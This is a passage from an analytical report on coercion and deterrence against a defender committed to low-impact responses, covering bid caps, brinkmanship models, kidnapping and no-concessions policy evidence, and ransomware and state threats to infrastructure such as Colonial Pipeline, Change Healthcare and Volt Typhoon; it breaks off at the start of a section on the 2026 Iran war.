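Once a contest has begun, raising the defender's limit from 3 to 9 doesn't benefit the defender, because the extra spending cancels out the gain from winning more often. The higher limit helps earlier, when the attacker decides whether to start. Suppose the attacker must first spend 2 on preparation, such as finding a way into the electricity company's network. It will start only if it expects to gain more than 2 from the contest, so any limit above 8 deters it. The defender then keeps a prize worth 10 without spending anything. Raising the limit from 3 to 7 would not deter this attacker, but raising it to 9 would. If preparation cost 7.5, a limit of 3 would be enough.

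A low limit also deters attackers who do not want the prize much. If the prize were worth only 2.5 to the attacker, the attacker could not profit from outbidding a defender willing to spend 3. The attacker's expected gain would be 0 and the defender's would be 7.5. Whether a limit deters attacks therefore depends on how it compares with what the prize is worth to likely attackers.

The result changes if both sides have the same limit. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied two lobbyists competing for a political favour, such as a government contract, with a cap on what either may spend. If we cap both sides at 3 in the example above and split ties evenly, each spends 3 and wins half the time. Each then expects to gain 2, whereas limiting only the defender gave the attacker 7 and the defender 0.

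A shared limit can raise the total cost of a contest. Suppose a favour is worth 20 to one lobbyist and 10 to the other. With no cap, Che and Gale's formulas imply that the two spend 7.5 in total on average and that the keener lobbyist wins 75 percent of the time. With a cap of 4.5, both spend the maximum, for a total of 9, and each wins half the time. The less keen lobbyist spends more under the cap because its rival can no longer outspend it.

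These results depend on the details of the cap. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, found that each tie-breaking rule leads to a different set of equilibria. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, report a finding by Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein that a cap has no effect if it is not rigid, that is, if its effect on the cost of lobbying is continuous. A mutual limit would therefore protect a defender only if the attacker could not exceed it. An intruder prepared to black out a city has shown no sign of accepting such a limit.

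Auction models leave out two features of the electricity company's problem. A bid costs only the bidder, but an attacker's escalation also harms the defender and often other people. A defender can also stop matching the attacker without conceding, whereas an auctioneer hands over the prize as soon as one side stops bidding.

### Bidding in risk

Some threats are too terrible to carry out deliberately. An illustration quoted by History News Network has two captives at the edge of a cliff. If one gives in, the other wins a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to drag them both over, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and the other must then decide how much risk of an accidental fall to accept. This is brinkmanship, and Schelling called such a threat one "that leaves something to chance".

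Schelling (1980) gives a similar example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the driver until the car speeds up, and from then on both are in danger until the hitchhiker complies. The threat works because the danger grows with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

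How much risk a side should accept depends on what it could gain and lose. Let V be the value of the prize and D the loss in a disaster. A side that stands firm against a risk r gets the prize with probability 1 − r and loses D with probability r. If conceding is worth 0, standing firm is better when

(1 − r)V − rD > 0, or r < V/(V + D).

The side's critical risk is V/(V + D). Schelling derives the same threshold, 1/(1 + X), with the prize set at 1 and the loss at X.

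With V = 10 and D = 90, the critical risk is 10/100, or 10 percent. Suppose these values apply to both sides, but the defender has a public rule against accepting a risk above 1 percent. The attacker can then make the defender yield by creating a risk only slightly above 1 percent. By the defender's own valuation, standing firm at 1.1 percent would have been worth 0.989 × 10 − 0.011 × 90, or about 8.9, which it gives up to keep its rule.

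The attacker does not have to be reckless to make this threat. Any critical risk above 1.1 percent is enough, and someone who values the prize at 10 and would lose almost 900 in a disaster meets that threshold. An intruder working from abroad might lose only 1 if the city went dark, which would give it a critical risk of 91 percent. The two sides then hardly share the risk, and the defender faces a plain threat of harm.

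A defender's low limit on risk makes each attempt to exploit it less dangerous, although it may tempt more attackers to try. Schelling argues that the best threat is the smallest one that works, because a threat can fail for reasons its maker did not foresee. The other side may misunderstand it, may already have committed itself, or may not have time to comply before the accident happens. An attacker who knows that the defender will accept only a 1 percent risk knows that a very small risk is enough to make the defender back down. The resulting contest is less dangerous than one between two sides that would both accept a 10 percent risk.

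The rule must specify whether the 1 percent limit applies to each step or to the whole crisis. If it applies to each step, an attacker who adds a risk of 0.9 percent at a time never triggers it, and after ten steps the total risk is about 8.6 percent. If it applies to the whole crisis, the defender yields at the second step. The rule must also specify whose actions count toward the limit. The calculation above assumes that the defender counts any risk that follows from its refusal. If the defender counts only risks that it creates itself, it can keep isolating machines while the attacker makes threats, and a threat that carries a 1.1 percent risk need not make it yield.

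All this assumes that both sides know the values and the risks. Daniel Ellsberg doubted that they would. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), he argues that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and he calls successful blackmail an art. But a defender who publishes a numerical limit removes much of the attacker's guesswork.

### When neither side knows the other's resolve

In the cliff story, the captive who accepts more risk wins. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that this can be wrong when each side is uncertain of the other's resolve. In Powell (1988), *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, two states take turns bargaining during a nuclear crisis, and the more resolved one may lose. A state may even become less likely to win, and expect a worse result, as its resolve increases.

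A calculation simpler than Powell's model shows how a resolute side may quit because it expects its opponent to stay in. Suppose a side must run a 5 percent risk of disaster to stay in the contest for one more round. If disaster is avoided, it wins a prize worth 10 if the other side then quits, and quits itself if not. If it thinks the other side will quit with probability s, and disaster would mean a loss of D, staying in is worth 0.95 × 10s − 0.05D.

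A side with D = 90 has a critical risk of 10 percent and should stay in only if s is above about 47 percent. A side with D = 150 has a critical risk of about 6 percent and needs s above about 79 percent. If the first side thinks its opponent is 40 percent likely to quit and the second thinks its opponent is 90 percent likely to quit, the first drops out and the second stays in and wins, although it is less resolved.

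A defender with a public limit of 1 percent risk cannot win this way, because the attacker knows it will quit at any higher risk, so s is 1. The defender may still be uncertain about the attacker, but that helps it little, because its rule requires it to yield regardless of what it believes.

Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, so a defender cannot assume that announcing its limit will calm things down. He found, too, that a defender may not make a challenge less likely by giving a potential attacker a larger stake in the status quo.

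In the model, both states fear the same catastrophe and apply pressure only by raising the risk of it. Powell changed this assumption in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989), where states inflict limited damage to make the threat of further punishment credible.

### The trade-off between power and risk

Standard accounts of brinkmanship ignore military strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, Powell (2015) added it by assuming that bringing more force makes an attacker more likely to win a limited war but also makes the fighting more dangerous. According to Schram, whose own model appears below, Powell's defender can then choose how much nuclear risk to create without changing its chance of winning the conventional war.

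Powell's main result is that the attacker uses less force the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve. An example with illustrative numbers, not Powell's, shows why, and what happens when the defender tolerates little risk. The prize is again worth 10 to the attacker, and a disaster would mean a loss of 90. A small force wins 40 percent of the time and lets the defender create up to a 2 percent risk of disaster. A large force wins 80 percent of the time but lets the defender create up to a 12 percent risk.

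| Attacker's choice | Gain if the defender creates as much risk as it can | Gain if the defender stops at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Small force | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Large force | −3.8 | 7.0 |

The attacker brings the small force against a defender who will use all the risk available, because it would lose by bringing the large one. If the defender is known to stop at a 1 percent risk, the attacker brings the large force and expects to gain more than three times as much. A known low limit may therefore affect the scale of an attack as well as whether one occurs.

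Powell's 2015 model also formalises the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear danger can discourage large wars while encouraging small ones. The more risk each increase in force adds, the less likely conflict becomes at high levels of violence and the more likely it becomes at lower levels. Schram cites the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan as a case of restraint that fits Powell's account. A defender committed to low-impact responses may face more small conflicts without gaining protection from large ones, because the danger restrains an attacker only if the defender is prepared to let it grow.

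For an electricity company, the weakest assumption is that a larger attack always lets the defender respond more dangerously. An intruder who seizes twice as many machines may be no more exposed than before. The intruder then faces no trade-off between power and risk, and even a defender willing to accept high risk could not use that willingness to restrain the attack.

### Risk that comes from visible forces

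In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the defender sets the level of nuclear risk only indirectly, by choosing its conventional forces. The attacker can see these forces, which determine who is likely to win and how dangerous the fighting would be. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, assumes that evenly matched armies fight for longer and that a longer war gives more opportunity for an accident, a misread warning or an attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The danger is therefore greatest when each side has an even chance of winning and smallest when one side is much stronger.

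In the game, the defender chooses its forces, the attacker decides whether to challenge, and the defender then fights or gives way. To deter the attacker, the defender needs enough force that it would rather fight than give way and that the attacker expects to lose by fighting.

Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The first condition requires p to be at least p_D and the second requires it to be at least p_C, where

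p_D = 1 − αv_D/(c_D + nN_D) and p_C = αv_C/(c_C + nN_C).

Here v is the value of the prize, c is the cost of fighting per unit of time, and N is the loss in a nuclear exchange. D marks the defender's quantities and C the attacker's. The number n is the rate at which the war could turn nuclear by accident, and α sets how quickly it would end by conventional means. The defender must meet whichever requirement is higher.

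More nuclear risk makes fighting worse for both sides, so it raises the first requirement and lowers the second. The next table shows this with α = 1, a prize worth 10, fighting costs of 11 and a nuclear loss of 90 for each side, except in the last row. These values are again illustrative.

| Case | Chance of winning at which the defender will fight | Chance at which the attacker is deterred | Required for deterrence |
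|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear risk (n = 0) | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Some risk (n = 0.1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More risk (n = 0.2) | 66% | 34% | 66% |
| Some risk (n = 0.1), defender would lose 990 | 91% | 50% | 91% |

With some nuclear risk, the defender can deter with much weaker forces because the attacker fears the war. With more risk, the defender needs stronger forces again because it fears the war too. In the last row, the defender would lose 990 in a disaster, which gives it a critical risk of 1 percent. It needs a 91 percent chance of winning before it will fight, although a 50 percent chance would deter the attacker if it believed the defender would resist.

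A fixed limit on risk has a similar effect. At n = 0.1, a war between equal forces has a 2.4 percent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, so a defender that will not accept more than 1 percent could not fight it. To bring the risk below 1 percent and still expect to win, the defender needs at least an 89 percent chance of winning, because a war that one-sided ends quickly. In this model, a side with a low tolerance for risk can therefore deter attackers, but it needs overwhelming forces that they can see.

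Schram argues that nuclear risk tends to help the defender when both sides value the prize highly, and he gives West Germany as an example. When both value it less, the defender's own reluctance to fight is more likely to be the problem. He suggests that this could help explain why the United States did not use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since the added danger might have required an even larger conventional commitment to keep the United States willing to fight. An attacker that knows the danger will stop the defender from fighting can make a challenge safely, even if it does not want the prize much and would hate a nuclear war.

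The model also predicts fewer wars as nuclear risk rises. Some are avoided because the defender deters the attacker, but others because the defender gives way.

Two of Schram's results are more encouraging for a cautious defender. In one version of the model, the attacker does not know how much the defender values the prize. A resolved defender can then prove its resolve without fighting, by building forces that a less resolved one would not pay for. In Powell's 2015 model, by contrast, raising the risk harms a state only if war breaks out, so a defender can demonstrate resolve only by sometimes going to war. In another version of Schram's model, the defender can adjust the nuclear risk as well as its forces. When its own fear of nuclear war is the obstacle to deterrence, it does better by making the war less likely to turn nuclear, because it then becomes more willing to fight and needs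 less force to deter the attacker.

Schram uses the Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 to illustrate the value of speed. He treats the Soviet Union as the defender of the existing order and the West as the potential challenger. Thirty thousand Soviet troops invaded, surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution within eight days. When Khrushchev's son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that everything happened so quickly that "possibly they simply did not have time ...". Schram acknowledges that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly, so the case fits his model but cannot show that nuclear risk caused the Soviet decision.

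Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for a defender committed to low-impact responses. Schram assumes that some available level of force would make the defender willing to fight, but this may be false if the defender's tolerance is very low. He lets only the defender build up its forces and notes that some results would weaken if the attacker could too. The attacker in the model also cannot raise the danger separately, as an intruder does by threatening a blackout. In the model, a quick, overwhelming response is safe because it shortens the war, but the electricity company's quickest response is the regional shutdown that its rule forbids.

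## Taking hostages

A defender with no limit on its use of force can usually remove an attacker, though this causes some harm. When the attacker holds a hostage, the same force may kill the person the defender wants to protect. The risk to the hostage then limits how much force the defender can use, even if it never adopted a limit itself.

Suppose a government can end a hostage-taking by giving in, which frees everyone but means a loss of 30, or by an assault, which kills the hostages with probability r. If it values their lives at W, the assault is better only when rW is less than 30. With W = 100, the government should accept a risk of up to 30 percent. With W = 1,000 it should accept only 3 percent, and with W = 3,000 only 1 percent, which is as low as the public limit in the brinkmanship example. Attackers choose whom to seize, so they have a large influence on the limit. If the hostages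 would have a 10 percent chance of dying even after a concession, each limit rises by 10 percentage points.

When an attacker takes hostages, a defender with a low limit on the impact of its responses reaches that limit sooner than others would. If the intruder in the electricity network sets the seized machines to black out the city as soon as anyone disconnects one, isolating a single machine causes the blackout that the company's rule forbids.

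Police know where the hostages are in a siege, but kidnappers hide theirs, which often rules out an assault. Dolnik (2003) compares the two situations and notes that most kidnappings fail to meet at least half of the usual conditions for successful negotiation. Negotiators have still resolved most kidnappings.

### Selten's kidnapping game

A kidnapper who threatens to kill his hostage has the same problem as Schelling's pirate, because carrying out the threat would destroy his leverage. The German economist Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in an early mathematical model of kidnapping, *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1976). *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends his game.

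The kidnapper hides the hostage and demands a ransom D. The family offers C, which may be lower. A low offer may provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage even though he gains nothing by it. The probability of this is

α = a(1 − C/D),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. Full payment removes the danger, and an offer of nothing raises it to a. If the kidnapper keeps his temper, he decides rationally whether to take the money and release the hostage or to kill. The police then catch him with probability q. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a loss of X. Killing the hostage brings him no ransom and at least as heavy a loss if he is caught. The family loses W if the hostage dies.

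Working backward, a rational kidnapper always releases the hostage. The family pays only because he might not act rationally. Its expected loss is

(1 − α)(1 − q)C + αW.

The offer that minimises this loss depends on the demand. The family pays in full up to a demand of

D₁ = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)].

Above D₁ its best offer falls as the demand rises, and reaches zero at D₂ = [a/(1 − a)] × [W/(1 − q)]. The next table shows this for the illustrative values a = 0.5, W = 90 and q = 0.25.

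| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills in anger | Ransom he can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 15 |
| 40 | 40 | 0% | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 37.5% | 9.4 |
| 120 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The kidnapper's best demand is 40, the highest the family will pay in full. At 80, each extra unit of money reduces the risk to the hostage by only half as much as it would at 40, so the family offers less and the hostage is in real danger. In equilibrium, the kidnapper asks for D₁, the family pays and the hostage goes free.

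The kidnapper needs to be only a little irrational to get a ransom. If a were 0.1, the family would still pay about 11 to avoid a 10 percent chance of a killing. The kidnapper profits from a danger he does not fully control, like the driver in Schelling's story who presses the accelerator.

The kidnapper takes a hostage only if his expected gain, aW/(1 + a) − qX, is positive. With the values in the table this gain is 30 − 0.25X, so he goes ahead if he would lose less than 120 by being caught. If better policing raises q from 0.25 to 0.5, the ransom rises from 40 to 60, because the family is more likely to recover its money. But the kidnapper's expected gain falls to 30 − 0.5X, so someone who would lose 80 by being caught no longer finds the crime worthwhile.

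Selten assumed that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether or not he kills. Iqbal and colleagues drop this assumption. If releasing a hostage makes capture more likely, for instance because the hostage can describe the kidnapper, even a rational kidnapper may prefer to kill. The police can avoid creating this incentive by pursuing killers at least as hard as kidnappers who release their hostages.

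The game also shows why a family would want to make a binding promise in advance not to pay. A kidnapper who knew that the family would offer nothing would expect only losses and would not take a hostage. Once he has the hostage, however, the family in the table expects to lose 45 by refusing and 30 by paying, so it would then want to break the promise.

### When a pledge never to concede works

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, and some have announced that they will never give in to hostage-takers. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in this way. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how often attempts to seize hostages fail. The attackers then decide whether to try. If they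 succeed, the government concedes or refuses. Until then it does not know how damaging a refusal will be, because it does not know who the hostages will be.

Some illustrative numbers show how the parts fit together. Let a concession be worth 10 to the attackers, while a refusal costs them 2 and a failed attempt costs them 5. If 40 percent of attempts fail and the government concedes with probability p, an attempt is worth

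0.6 × [10p − 2(1 − p)] − 0.4 × 5 = 7.2p − 3.2.

The attackers stay away if p, the chance that the government concedes, is below about 44 percent, so they don't have to be certain of a refusal. Security alone can also deter them if it makes more than two-thirds of attempts fail, even when the government is sure to concede.

A government will break its pledge if the hostages are valuable enough. Suppose conceding does the government 20 units of harm, while refusing does it 10 if the hostage is a junior official and 50 if the hostages are schoolchildren. It will refuse to concede for the official but will concede for the children. If attackers seized people at random and only a quarter of the victims were valuable enough to break the pledge, p would be 25 percent and the pledge would still deter them. But attackers who can choose their victims will choose the schoolchildren. In May 1974, after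 attackers seized schoolchildren at Maalot, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for them despite its no-negotiation policy. The Reagan administration exchanged arms for American hostages in 1985 and 1986.

A pledge never to concede fails against attackers who want something other than a concession, even if everyone believes it. If publicity made a refused demand worth 4 to them instead of −2, they would gain 0.4 on average by attacking a government that never conceded. According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge depends on credibility, complete information, attackers who gain only from concessions, and enough spending to stop hostage-taking from succeeding. In a later survey, *Terrorism* (2007), they count at least five such assumptions and conclude that these seldom hold in practice.

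A government could make its pledge more credible by increasing the penalty for breaking it, for example through a constitutional amendment. The need to protect its reputation may also make the pledge more credible if the government expects many more kidnappings. Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, observes that Lapan and Sandler did not analyse repeated kidnappings in detail. Her model builds on one by Heinrich Nax, in which some attackers are "kidnappers", who want a ransom, and others are "killers", who murder their hostages even if the government gives in. A government that would pay a kidnapper has no reason to pay a killer, so its decision depends on which type it thinks it faces.

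### Concessions and later kidnappings

The United States adopted its no-concessions policy in March 1973, after the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group killed two Americans and a Belgian. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reviews the evidence on whether the policy has worked. Jenkins began studying hostage cases at RAND in 1972, so some of the research he assesses is his own.

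Early cases in South America give mixed evidence on whether refusing demands deters kidnapping. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized three more foreign diplomats, and the number of prisoners released rose to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners for an American adviser. His captors killed him, and kidnappings there continued, many for publicity and without a demand. Argentina's government took a hard line, so guerrillas turned to companies, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible.

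Simple counts of kidnappings do not suggest that the US no-concessions policy protects Americans. A University of Maryland database lists 356 kidnappings of US nationals between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 of British, 143 of French and 108 of German nationals. The US and Britain, which have the clearest no-concessions policies, top the list, but these figures are not adjusted for how many people from each country were in dangerous places.

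Statistical studies of changes over time give more support to refusing concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions. Their model detects when the rate of kidnappings changes and estimates how far the kidnappers' earlier successes explain it. Those successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more in 1978–2013. On these estimates, Americans and Britons would have suffered many more kidnappings if their governments had paid.

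An earlier study, *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011), found the same tendency across a wider range of incidents, covering 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Governments negotiated in about a third of the cases, and the attackers won at least part of what they wanted in 16 percent. A 1 percent increase in a country's negotiation rate was associated with an increase of about 0.7 percent in an index of incidents, deaths and hostages. The link with successful negotiations was weaker, at about 0.4 percent, so attackers may be encouraged mainly by a government's willingness to talk at all. In monthly data for single countries, the index rose after more negotiation in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

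### What happens to the hostages

Hostages appear to fare much worse when their governments refuse to pay ransom. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) compares the fates of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards. Captors murdered 90 of them, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of the Britons and 25 percent of the Americans.

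Policy does not explain all of these differences. Jihadist groups were fighting the United States and had their own reasons to kill Americans. But France was also unpopular with them, and far more French hostages came home. In Nax's terms, the Islamic State acted as a kidnapper towards its continental European hostages in Syria, releasing 14 of 16, and as a killer towards its American hostages there, all four of whom died.

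French hostage deaths can be compared before and after a change in government policy. In 2010, after a failed raid to free the aid worker Michel Germaneau, whose captors then murdered him, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages in New America's database who died, 12 died after that raid. The number is small and the period was violent, but the change is hard to explain by hostility to France alone.

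### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues conclude that concessions cause more kidnappings, whereas New America finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Both can be right, because a group that receives a ransom learns that kidnapping pays and may expand its operations, then seize whatever foreigners it can find. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins summarises, found that jihadist groups often kidnapped opportunistically and showed little sign of choosing victims by nationality. If so, one country's ransoms endanger the citizens of every country, and comparing kidnappings by nationality will not reveal most of the harm.

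New America's comparison counts hostages without adjusting for how many people of each nationality were within kidnappers' reach. Brandt and colleagues track rates over time, but kidnappings of Europeans may have risen for other reasons. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

Countries' conduct differs less than their declared policies. According to figures that Jenkins takes from Brandt and colleagues, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 percent of American cases in 2001–2013 and in 23.8 percent of cases involving the countries known for paying. Washington does not stop families, companies or other governments from paying for Americans, so kidnappers may reasonably expect someone to pay. Many payments are secret, and some European governments deny paying at all. When researchers miss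 a payment, a concession looks like a refusal in their data.

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners. A rough calculation can assume that ransom policy explains the whole difference and that paying leads to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings. For every 100 people taken under a policy of refusal, 47 would die. Under a policy of paying, kidnappers would take 164 to 187 people and kill about 20 to 22 of them. Refusal would save hostages' lives only if it kept the death rate below about 22 percent.

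This calculation probably overstates the benefit of concessions, since hostility accounts for some of the American deaths and ransoms pay for other attacks. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. The importance of ransom income varies from group to group. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* puts ransoms at no more than 4 percent of the Islamic State's income in 2014. But Argentina's guerrillas could raise more from one kidnapping than Uruguay's guerrillas raised from about 30 bank robberies.

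### Rescue by force

A government that refuses hostage-takers' demands can try to rescue the hostages. In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a crowded Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw from Chechnya. After three days Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building and stormed it. They killed the militants, but about 130 of the more than 800 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

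In 1985, hijackers forced an American airliner to land in Lebanon and demanded, among other things, that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. After weeks of diplomacy they released all the hostages except one, whom they had murdered. Israel freed some prisoners during the talks and 700 more afterwards, and the United States promised not to retaliate against Lebanon. These concessions would have had to lead to well over 100 further deaths to match the death toll of the Moscow assault. However, the demands were very different, since Israel could release prisoners in a few weeks, while Russia could hardly have ended a war in three days. The militants in the theatre also had explosives and might have killed everyone.

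Force can be the better choice when the captors are likely to kill anyway. In 1981 a unit of Italy's Red Brigades murdered a business executive on the 47th day of his captivity, despite desperate efforts to negotiate. Six months later the same unit kidnapped an American general, James Dozier, and Italian commandos freed him on the 42nd day.

In New America's database, 20 percent of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death. Such a raid could be worth the risk for an American, who otherwise had a one in four chance of being freed, but usually not for a European whose government would pay a ransom. In 2014 American forces raided an al-Qaeda hideout in Yemen to free an American journalist, Luke Somers. Somers and a South African hostage, Pierre Korkie, both died. Korkie had been hours from release after a ransom payment of $200,000.

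Refusing to pay ransom makes a rescue by force more attractive, because the hostages have less to lose. A defender that refuses to pay and also rules out risky rescues gives up both usual ways of getting a hostage back. It may still persuade an intermediary to help, or wait for the captors to tire, but the hostage suffers most of the consequences of its restraint.

### Paying first and arresting later

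Some defenders give in to save the hostage and go after the kidnappers once the hostage is safe. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, often with help from the FBI, yet the crime is uncommon. Jenkins attributes this to the high probability of arrest and severe punishment, and he concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. This fits Selten's game, in which a high enough qX deters a kidnapper even when the family is certain to pay. Italy and Colombia both banned ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

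Arrests after a release put no hostage at risk, so they suit a defender with a low limit. But they can be harsh. Brazil followed each release of prisoners with a crackdown, reportedly arresting 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, and its interrogators commonly used torture. For this approach to work, the defender must also be able to reach the kidnappers. Criminals who extort money from hospitals or pipeline companies by attacking their computers may be in another country, where the victim's police cannot arrest them.

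## Threatening critical infrastructure

An attacker who threatens a power grid, a pipeline or a shipping lane puts pressure on everyone who depends on it, most of whom have no say in whether the defender gives in. A kidnapper, by contrast, holds particular people, and a family or a government decides whether to bargain for them.

### Why infrastructure suits the attacker

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society needs to function, such as electricity, water, fuel and hospitals. When these fail, most of the harm falls on people outside the dispute. The machines in the electricity example belong to the company, but a blackout would also stop traffic lights and dialysis machines across the city. If the company counts all that harm toward its limit, a threat to the city exceeds the limit at once. The residents may also press the company to give in, because they would suffer if it refused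 and have no stake in the machines.

An attacker can often repeat the harm, so it keeps its leverage after carrying out a threat, unlike a kidnapper who kills his hostage. An intruder might cut the power for a day, restore it and cut it again. Suppose the company values the contested machines at 10 and each blackout does 3 worth of harm. It would rather suffer one blackout than concede. But suppose that after each blackout the engineers find and close the intruder's access with probability x. The company should then expect 1/x blackouts and 3/x worth of harm, so it should refuse to concede only if 3/x is less than 10, or x is above 30 percent. For example, it should hold out if x is 50 percent, because it expects to lose 6, but concede if x is 20 percent, because it expects to lose 15, provided that conceding ends the blackouts.

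The defender may also have no way to respond on a similar scale. A criminal gang has no power grid to target in return, and switching off a hostile state's grid would harm civilians who took no part in the attack, which a low-impact commitment forbids. That leaves the defender with much smaller responses, such as expelling the intruder and repairing the damage.

### Access placed in advance

States can prepare such threats years before they need them. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory with agencies from four allied countries, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Based on their work at infrastructure organisations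 that the group had broken into, the agencies concluded that it was positioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

Officials said such attacks would endanger the physical safety of Americans and "impede military readiness" (TSA, 2024). Endangering civilians is a form of punishment, which might make an American president hesitate to enter a war. Slowing the movement of American forces is closer to denial, because it would work even if the president did not hesitate. The Washington Times (2026) lists targets that fit both purposes: communications, energy, transport and water networks in the continental United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In May 2026 a new government web page still warned that Chinese hackers had access they could use to disrupt and destroy the systems that run this infrastructure.

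Like Schelling's minefield, this access can have an effect without anyone stating a demand. American agencies may even have delivered the warning on China's behalf by publishing the discovery. But they also gave utilities a reason to search their networks and guidance on how to do it. Removing an intruder harms no one, so a commitment to low-impact responses allows it at any time before a crisis.

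The officials inferred from the group's choice of targets and its behaviour that it had gained access to prepare for sabotage. No American government has yet had to respond to the attacks themselves, or to an open Chinese threat to carry them out during a war over Taiwan.

### Criminal extortion

Criminals have threatened infrastructure much more often, usually with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a group called DarkSide attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack might spread to the control systems. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and panic buying emptied petrol stations across the Southeast.

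Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, almost immediately. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. A month later the US Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, worth only about $2.3 million because the price had fallen.

The largest disruption in the Colonial case came from the company's decision to shut the pipeline as a precaution. A company with a strict low-impact commitment could not have shut it so readily, and would have had to judge whether the intruders could reach the controls. If it had kept pumping and judged wrongly, the harm might have been worse. A rule against high-impact action therefore needs to specify what the defender should do when both acting and waiting could harm the public.

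The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did more damage. Change, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes insurance claims and payments for a large share of American patients. After the group ALPHV, or BlackCat, locked its systems, pharmacies struggled to check patients' insurance and many hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. The intruders also took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and put the attack's total cost for 2024 at about $3 billion.

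The ransom was about 0.7 percent of the eventual cost. If the company had foreseen a loss of that size, paying would have made sense as long as it reduced the loss by more than 0.7 percent. This is why a clear demand for a modest sum can succeed where a political demand would not. But the payment did not end the extortion. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept the money from the partner who carried out the attack, and a second group, RansomHub, then claimed to have the data and demanded another payment. Even when a victim can confirm that its files are back, it has no way to confirm that the thief has deleted every copy.

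These cases also differ from most kidnappings because the people at risk, those short of fuel or medicine, were strangers to the company that decided whether to pay. Their total losses were larger than the ransom. A company that considered everyone's losses would be easier to coerce than one that considered only its own. This puts a conscientious defender at a disadvantage, for the same reason that a family's love for a hostage raises the ransom.

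### Gulf energy and shipping in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran shows what happens when an attacker threatens infrastructure and its opponents are willing to use great force. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that carries about one-fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. This report treats Iran as the attacker in the contest over the strait because it seized control of a passage that others had used freely.

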